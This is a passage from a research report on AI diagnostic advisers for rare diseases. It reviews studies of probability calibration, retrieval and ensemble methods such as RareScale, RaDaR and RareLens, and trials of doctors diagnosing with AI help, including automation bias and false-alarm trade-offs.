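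A second test was whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with a weaker version of the pattern, and Llama's decisions on the fever task broke the pattern.

The models' probabilities were also inconsistent with each other. For example, if 40% of similar patients exercise, and a model estimates the chance of diabetes at 10% for those who do and 20% for those who don't, its estimate for a patient whose exercise habits aren't given should be the weighted average, 16%. The models' estimates typically differed from this kind of average by much more than a simple statistical model's did, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily give consistent probabilities.

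Yamin and colleagues conclude that stated probabilities are imperfect but informative, which seems right for the stronger models. The study doesn't show whether this holds for a disease with a probability of 0.1%, where a small absolute discrepancy could determine whether a model mentions the disease or ignores it. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often chose actions that didn't fit its own probabilities unless it could reason first, which is another reason to test a model's probabilities and recommendations together.

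### Low probabilities outside medicine

Forecasting contests offer more data on stated probabilities, since every question eventually gets an answer. The results don't all agree. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 real events and found the selected models better calibrated than the betting markets it used as a baseline. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites work in which leading models overestimated the probability of events on prediction markets, and in which models that reasoned at length were worse calibrated. According to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), overconfidence is worst for events that models consider likely. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated for probabilities up to about 70%.

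Forecasting results don't settle how well models handle a 1-in-1,000 chance, because people seldom set questions about things that almost certainly won't happen. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes. The best bots came close to a team of professional forecasters, but the tournament had only 297 scored questions. Even if every forecast had been very low, that would be too few to reliably distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.

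A more revealing test is to have models forecast a range of outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the early part of a series, such as weekly measles cases, and asked for five points on the range of possible future values. The highest was the value that the true figure should have a 10% chance of exceeding. Their measles data covered 1,339 seasons in American states from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine.

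More capable models made more accurate forecasts two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate ones 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). They detected the accelerating growth but extended it too far, so they set the top of the range much too high for ordinary seasons. In this report's terms, they overcalled the severe epidemic. Their higher estimates fit the severe seasons better, but there were too few of those to offset the errors in ordinary seasons.

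The same pattern appeared with Covid-19 cases, American house prices before the 2008 crash and hyperinflation, though the researchers chose those series because the trend had broken. It didn't appear with influenza, which grows less explosively. Telling the models what the numbers represented helped with Covid-19 but not with hyperinflation. In one forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. An adviser can likewise mention an alternative explanation for a patient's symptoms without giving it any weight.

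Using the Brier score on yes-or-no questions didn't reveal the problem. When asked whether cases will pass 1,000, a model that expects 2,000 and one that expects two million can give the same answer and get the same score. On a simulated strategy game, the more capable models did better on the Brier score but worse on a score that covered the whole range of possible outcomes. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of score. For medical advisers, the equivalent would be to score the probabilities given to all the diseases on the list, as well as whether the first one was right.

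### A specification

A well-calibrated adviser on rare cases would do the following:

1. Put the likeliest cause first and say roughly how likely it is.
2. Mention a rare cause when it is probable enough to justify some particular step, and name that step. The step may be as small as watching for a new symptom.
3. Give low probabilities as counts, such as "about 1 in 1,000", and say which group of people the count describes.
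4. State separately how likely a disease is and how quickly the patient should act.
5. Ask first for any missing fact that would change the advice, unless the patient may need emergency care.
6. Say what would change the ranking, and set a date for another look even if nothing new happens.
7. Give the same probability for the same facts however the question is worded, and recommend steps that fit it.

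Researchers can test each of these. They could add an irrelevant detail to a case and see whether the adviser's probability estimate changes, then add a relevant one and see whether it changes by the right amount. The test should include patients who have the rare disease and many more who don't, and researchers should report missed cases and false alarms separately for each threshold.

Suppose a 42-year-old office worker has had an aching back for eight months and finds it increasingly hard to climb stairs or get out of a chair. The worker takes no medicines and has no family history of muscle disease. A good answer might read as follows, with invented probabilities:

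> The most likely cause is a common back or hip problem, together with some loss of fitness. That explains about 8 in 10 cases like yours. Trouble getting out of a chair can also mean that the muscles themselves are weak, and about 1 in 100 people your age with these symptoms has a muscle disease. That is unlikely, but worth checking because some of these diseases can be treated. I suggest seeing your doctor within two weeks for a test of the strength in your hips and thighs, and a blood test for creatine kinase, which leaks out of damaged muscle. Clear weakness, high creatine kinase or breathlessness when you lie flat would make a muscle disease much more likely, and you would then need to see a specialist. Normal strength and a normal blood test would make it less likely, but would not rule it out. If the stairs are no easier in six weeks, I suggest going back even if the tests were normal.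 If you have trouble breathing, cannot control your bladder or bowels, or feel numb between your legs, you need to be seen in an emergency department now.

The answer doesn't name Pompe disease, which is one of many muscle diseases that the same two checks could reveal. Researchers can test its estimate that 1 in 100 people with this history have a muscle disease. If the estimate is right and 1,000 such people receive the answer, between 4 and 17 of them should turn out to have one, allowing for chance. If 40 did, the estimate would be far too low, and if only one did, it would be too high.

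## What makes an AI adviser better at rare cases, and do doctors decide better with its help?

Several methods help AI systems find more rare diseases, including searching databases, using an expert system's knowledge and combining the answers of several models. Doctors also diagnose rare diseases more accurately with AI help. In a randomised trial in January 2026, doctors who had a specialised model got 49% of cases right, compared with 28% for doctors who had only internet search. But most of these tests, including that trial, used only patients with rare diseases, so we can't tell from them whether false alarms become more or less common.

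Researchers have tested only one of the methods below, combining several models, on how well it distinguishes patients with a rare disease from patients without one. Such a test is needed to show whether a method reduces both missed diagnoses and false alarms or reduces one while increasing the other.

### Looking things up

Connecting a language model to search tools and databases roughly doubled its accuracy in the DeepRare study. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a model with a more structured kind of lookup. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that links genetic variants to genes, genes to diseases and diseases to symptoms. The model can start from a patient's variant, follow the links to a disease and check whether the symptoms fit. Lookup helped most when the patient's notes came with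 a list of suspicious variants, probably because a variant is a precise thing to look up, while a symptom like tiredness matches hundreds of diseases.

Lookup works less well if the system first reduces the patient's record to a list of search terms. RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first for 68% of patients when it read their full hospital notes, but for only 19% when it got just the symptoms a program had extracted. The notes also contained family history, test results and responses to treatment. Some of these may have revealed what the doctors already suspected, so the gap could be smaller for a patient nobody has begun to investigate.

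The same problem complicates a comparison between DeepRare and RaDaR, a model that doesn't look anything up. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones, which GPT-4o wrote from databases of disease symptoms (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026). This team also made RareArena, but not RareLens. The table shows how often each system listed the right disease among its top five diagnoses at three Chinese hospitals.

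| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, symptoms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

RaDaR did far better than DeepRare when RaDaR had the full notes. When RaDaR had only a list of symptoms, which is DeepRare's main input, DeepRare did better at two of the three hospitals. RaDaR's advantage therefore seems to come from reading the notes, and a system that read them and also looked things up might do better than either. DeepRare was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because one of its search tools was offline and only part of its library of earlier cases was available.

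All of these patients had rare diseases. Looking things up could reduce both missed diagnoses and false alarms, since a database can show how common a disease is as well as its symptoms. But a search of rare-disease databases returns rare diseases for any patient, so it could also lead to more false alarms.

### Pairing an LLM with an expert system

Expert systems are older programs that diagnose patients using rules written by specialists. Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025), in *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, used one that descends from Internist-1, a program from the early 1980s. For every disease it covers, medical experts had scored each finding from 1 to 5 on how strongly it suggests the disease (roughly its positive predictive value) and how often patients with the disease have it (roughly its sensitivity).

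Their method, RareScale, passes this knowledge to a language model in three steps:

1. The expert system invents patients with 575 rare diseases, and an LLM turns each patient into a conversation with a doctor.
2. A small language model learns from about 30,000 of these conversations to suggest up to five rare diseases.
3. For a new patient, a large model makes its own list of five diagnoses, looks at the small model's suggestions, and picks the best five from both. It can reject all the rare ones.

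The table shows the results for GPT-4o on 3,403 conversations.

| | Right disease first | In the top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| With rare diseases suggested by GPT-4o itself | 26.0% | 52.7% |
| With rare diseases suggested by RareScale | 33.1% | 74.4% |

Asking GPT-4o to think of rare diseases made it slightly worse, so the gain came from the expert system's knowledge. RareScale raised how often the right disease made the list much more than how often it ranked first. That is a good result for a family doctor, because a rare disease usually belongs on the list below a common one.

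The gain is probably exaggerated, because the same expert system produced both the training and the test patients. The team also made the cases easier to diagnose than real ones by keeping only invented patients for whom the system ranked the intended disease first, and by dropping diseases it could rarely identify from symptoms, such as Friedreich's ataxia.

The test included nobody with a common disease. The small model was trained only on patients with rare diseases, so it would presumably suggest rare diseases even for a patient with a cold, and the large model would have to reject them. Schumacher and colleagues expect that the small model would suggest too many rare diseases if used alone. The large model may not reliably reject these suggestions. In the Mount Sinai study, adding one detail, such as a trip abroad, was often enough to make leading models choose an unlikely disease, and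 a list of named diseases is a stronger hint than that.

Schumacher and colleagues propose that doctors could use RareScale only after treatment for a common disease has failed. Patients who haven't recovered are more likely to have something rare, so more of its suggestions would be right. But the delay could be dangerous for an infection such as legionnaires' disease, the kind of case they have in mind.

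### Counting words as a check

A much simpler program can serve as a second opinion. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, had GPT-4o pick out five clues from an exam question, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid". Their program then counted how often each clue appeared near the name of each possible disease in a huge collection of text, and gave each disease a score:

score = sum of ln(times the disease and each clue appear together) − (number of clues − 1) × ln(times the disease appears)

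The program adds a tiny constant to each count so that it never takes the logarithm of zero. The score is Bayes' rule, simplified by treating the clues as independent of one another once the disease is known and by using the disease's share of the text as its base rate.

One question describes a 35-year-old woman with a drooping eyelid, double vision and weakness that gets worse with exercise. Of the five options, the formula ranks the correct answer, the rare disease myasthenia gravis, first. It ranks polymyositis, a muscle disease, second and multiple sclerosis last. Multiple sclerosis appears near "muscle weakness" 27,264 times, about twice as often as polymyositis, but it ranks lower because people write about it in so many contexts.

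Jia and colleagues tested the method on 719 questions with five options each. They compared it with two language models. They also combined the two approaches, keeping the language model's answer if the counting program ranked it in the top three and otherwise using the program's first choice.

| Language model | Counting alone | Language model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 46.7% | 44.1% | 47.3% |
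| LLaMA 65B | 44.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |

Only the improvement for LLaMA was statistically significant. Both models are old and weak, and a check that is wrong more than half the time could do little to help a model that gets nearly all such questions right.

Agreement between the two methods may be more useful than the combined answer. OLMo and the counting program agreed on 38% of questions. They were right 65% of the time when they agreed, while OLMo was right 31% of the time when they disagreed. An adviser could ask another question before answering when the methods disagree, which might reduce both missed diagnoses and false alarms. The accuracy figures combine common and rare diseases, so they don't show whether this would work equally well for rare ones.

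Like a language model, the counting program depends on how often people write about a disease. But its base rate is a separate term in the formula, so a developer could replace it with the disease's real prevalence.

### Combining models that disagree

RareLens combines several language models' answers about the same patient, and learns from past cases how much weight to give each answer. For screening, ten models each score the patient's risk of a rare disease, and a program trained on cases with known diagnoses combines the scores. A smaller model learns to imitate the combined result, so that hospitals can run it on their own computers. For diagnosis, 11 models each suggest five diseases. Together they suggest an average of about 27 different diseases per patient, and a ranking program orders these by how many models suggested each one, how highly they ranked it and how confident they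 were. Combining models can work because several may suggest the right disease while making different mistakes.

At a first visit, RareLens ranked the correct diagnosis first for 65.5% of patients, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5, the best single model evaluated. With later test results, the figures were 88.4% and 81.0%. All 8,567 patients had a rare disease.

The screening test did include patients without a rare disease. RareLens's screening module had the highest specificity of all the models tested, and it separated patients with and without a rare disease better than any single model or a simple average of the models' scores. This is evidence that combining models improves judgement and doesn't just make an adviser more likely to suggest rare diseases. But RareLens beat GPT-5 only narrowly, as the previous section showed.

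Chen and colleagues also report that the screening module corrected between 47% and 74% of each single model's mistakes. These percentages leave out the patients whom the single model got right and RareLens got wrong, so they overstate the module's advantage.

Combining models helps less when they make the same mistake. In cases where at least ten models had failed, the screening module was right 39% of the time, and the diagnostic module ranked the right disease first only 15% of the time. Models learn from largely the same text, so they may all overrate the same well-known diseases.

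### Letting a model decline to choose

An adviser that says when it can't identify a disease would prevent some wrong diagnoses and might prompt a wider search. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would do this. It replaced the correct answer in multiple-choice medical questions with an option to decline. The situation is similar when a doctor has considered three common diseases but the patient has a rare one.

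The hardest questions came from a medical journal's series of real cases. The newest model, GPT-5.2, was given three wrong answers and one option to decline, so random guessing would have led it to decline 25% of the time. It declined about half the time when the option read "None of the above", about 25% of the time when it read "I don't know", and about 20% when it read "I need assistance". When models had both "None of the above" and "I don't know" as options on these cases, they chose "I don't know" 5% of the time on average and a wrong diagnosis 71% of the time.

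Adding an "I don't know" option made some models choose wrong answers more often, even though they hardly ever used it. The effect was inconsistent. GPT-5.2 chose wrong answers 3 percentage points more often on the journal cases but 2 points less often on American licensing questions. When it wrote out its reasoning first, both effects reversed. Larger models generally had a wider gap between how often they found the right answer and how often they declined when there wasn't one. Writing out the reasoning helped models decline, but only by 2 to 9 points on average.

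Declining to answer reduces errors overall only if a model does it mainly when it would otherwise be wrong. A model that always declined would get a perfect score on the altered questions, but it would be useless because it would never give a diagnosis. Guo and colleagues didn't offer an option to decline when the right answer was on the list, so we can't tell from their test how many correct diagnoses a more cautious model would withhold. The test also wasn't specifically about rare diseases.

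### A randomised trial with RaDaR

Chen, Zhou and their team also tested whether RaDaR helps doctors. Through social media, they recruited 84 doctors in internal medicine, neurology or paediatrics from 28 hospitals, and randomly assigned them to use internet search either alone or with RaDaR. The search-only group was not allowed to use any language model. The 76 doctors who finished had a median of four years' experience.

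The 50 cases came from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, and each description stopped before the decisive test or the diagnosis. Each doctor received five cases from their own field and diagnosed each one twice, first unaided and then with the help they had been assigned.

| | Search only (40 doctors) | Search and RaDaR (36 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
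| Wrong answers that doctors were highly confident about | 27.1% | 65.9% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |

RaDaR raised accuracy by 21 percentage points compared with search alone (95% confidence interval 11 to 32 points). More doctors dropped out of the RaDaR group, but the dropouts can't explain the result. If each group started with 42 doctors and the six missing from the RaDaR group had got every case wrong, that group would still have averaged 42%.

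RaDaR reduced the share of doctors' answers that were wrong from 72% with search alone (144 of 200) to 51% (91 of 180). More worryingly, it raised the share that were both wrong and highly confident from about 20% (39 of 200) to 33% (60 of 180). A doctor who is confident in a wrong answer may stop looking, when an unsure one might have referred the patient or ordered another test.

The trial also made the task easier than it is in practice. Every patient had a rare disease, and the doctors had answered questions at enrolment about using AI for rare diseases, so they probably expected a rare diagnosis. Because the comparison group couldn't use a general chatbot, the trial doesn't show that doctors need a specialised model.

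### Twenty-three doctors and 1,287 cases

The RareLens team ran a study in which 23 doctors from ten hospitals assessed 1,287 cases, of which 371 were rare diseases and 916 were not. For each case, one doctor worked alone and another had access to RareLens. The doctor with access formed an impression first, then chose whether to look at RareLens's output, and made the final decision.

For each rare case, the doctor or system had to pass five steps in order: flag the case as high risk, include the right disease in the top five, rank that disease first after further tests, suggest a suitable treatment, and correctly predict at least one of three things about the patient's future.

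| Rare cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Also had the right disease in the top 5 | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Passed all five steps | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

RareLens made doctors much better at finding rare diseases and hardly changed their specificity. This is the best evidence so far that an AI adviser can help doctors miss fewer rare diseases without raising more false alarms.

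Doctors using RareLens still found fewer rare diseases than RareLens did alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that good collaboration takes more than showing doctors a model's output. They suggest that doctors may have distrusted advice that contradicted them or stuck to their first impression, though the study didn't measure either. They also cite an analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

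But the table leaves out false alarms, which change the comparison. The paper reports overall accuracy between 76.4% and 82.9% for the three groups. This implies that RareLens alone wrongly flagged at least 140 of the 916 patients without a rare disease, while doctors alone wrongly flagged at most 70. The next table applies these rates to 10,000 first visits where 1% of patients have a rare disease, assuming a specificity of about 93% for the doctors.

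| | Rare cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 37 | About 700 |
| Doctors with RareLens | 57 | About 700 |
| RareLens alone | 78 | At least 1,500 |

RareLens alone would find about 21 more cases than the assisted doctors but raise some 800 more false alarms, or nearly 40 for each extra case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A flag from an assisted doctor was also stronger evidence than a flag from RareLens, with a likelihood ratio of about 8 compared with 5 at most. So the doctors seem to have rejected a good deal of bad advice, as well as failing to follow some good advice.

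Chen and colleagues report that RareLens turned 49.8% of doctors' screening mistakes into correct answers and only 7.3% of their correct answers into mistakes. These figures compare two different doctors on the same case, so some of the changes would have happened without AI.

### When the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which some doctors were offered AI suggestions containing deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors offered error-free suggestions. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% of them chose to consult ChatGPT during the test, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only the doctors who consulted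 ChatGPT, they reduced those doctors' first-choice accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that bad advice is worse than none. The doctors given flawed suggestions may have been misled, or they may only have missed the help the others received. The cases were fictitious and not specifically about rare diseases.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied naturally occurring errors in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. They gave 28 doctors at a hospital in Chengdu five cases each of rare blood diseases. The doctors made a diagnosis, answered again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and answered a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. The suggestions helped the 14 less specialised doctors improve until their scores no longer differed significantly from those of the 14 blood specialists.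 The specialists didn't improve significantly.

When the right disease wasn't among the ten suggestions, doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that faulty output may mislead doctors, but their main measure doesn't separate answers that stayed the same from answers that got worse. A list without the right answer can't help much, so we would expect no improvement even from doctors who ignored it. The study shows more clearly that reading the model's reasoning didn't protect doctors from its mistakes.

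A general warning that AI can be wrong might not help much either. Suppose RareLens flagged patients at the rates in the last table, and a warning made doctors ignore half of its flags at random. They would avoid about 750 false alarms but also dismiss 39 people with a rare disease, which is the same trade as raising the threshold. To reduce both errors, a warning must make doctors doubt the wrong suggestions more than the right ones, for example by showing how probable each one is or which finding doesn't fit.

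### When most suggestions are wrong

In the RaDaR trial, a doctor who followed the model's first suggestion had a reasonable chance of being right. But in a family practice where 1% of patients have a rare disease, at most about 1 in 20 of RareLens's flags would be correct. At that rate, six in ten doctors would see at least ten false alarms before the first correct flag. Investigating every flag would put many healthy people through needless tests, but if doctors learned to dismiss the flags, the adviser would no longer help patients with rare diseases.

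Hospitals already deal with alert fatigue, in which doctors see so many unimportant warnings that they may stop reading the important ones. Doctors override most drug warnings from prescribing software, often with good reason, because many don't matter for the patient in question. These warnings are only a rough guide to how doctors would treat an AI adviser, since its flags for rare diseases might be less frequent and come with an explanation.

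Even in the RareLens study, where up to two-thirds of the system's flags were correct, assisted doctors failed to flag at least 80 of the 291 rare cases that RareLens had identified. They might ignore a larger share if nearly all the flags were wrong, but no study here followed doctors long enough to find out.

Experience could also teach doctors to trust the AI too little. If a doctor follows a false lead, a negative test may reveal the error within days, but if the doctor dismisses a correct one, nobody may find out until a different doctor makes the diagnosis years later. The doctors in Chengdu learned the right answer after every case, and they rated the AI's information much lower when it had missed the disease. A family doctor would rarely get such feedback and would mostly remember the false alarms.

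The number of suggestions matters as well as their accuracy. The RaDaR team also ran the model on the records of 113 patients as they stood at each hospital visit. In 61% of cases, it listed the eventual diagnosis before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of it, and the average lead across all patients was 1.9 months. But patients made an average of about 4.5 visits, and RaDaR could list up to ten diseases each time, so a doctor might have had up to 45 suggestions to consider for one patient, although many would have been repeats. The researchers didn't measure how much work the wrong suggestions would have caused.

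An adviser could keep doctors' attention by interrupting them only when a suggestion would change what they do next, and putting weaker possibilities in a list they can consult. Hospitals could also tell doctors what happened to the patients whose flags they dismissed.
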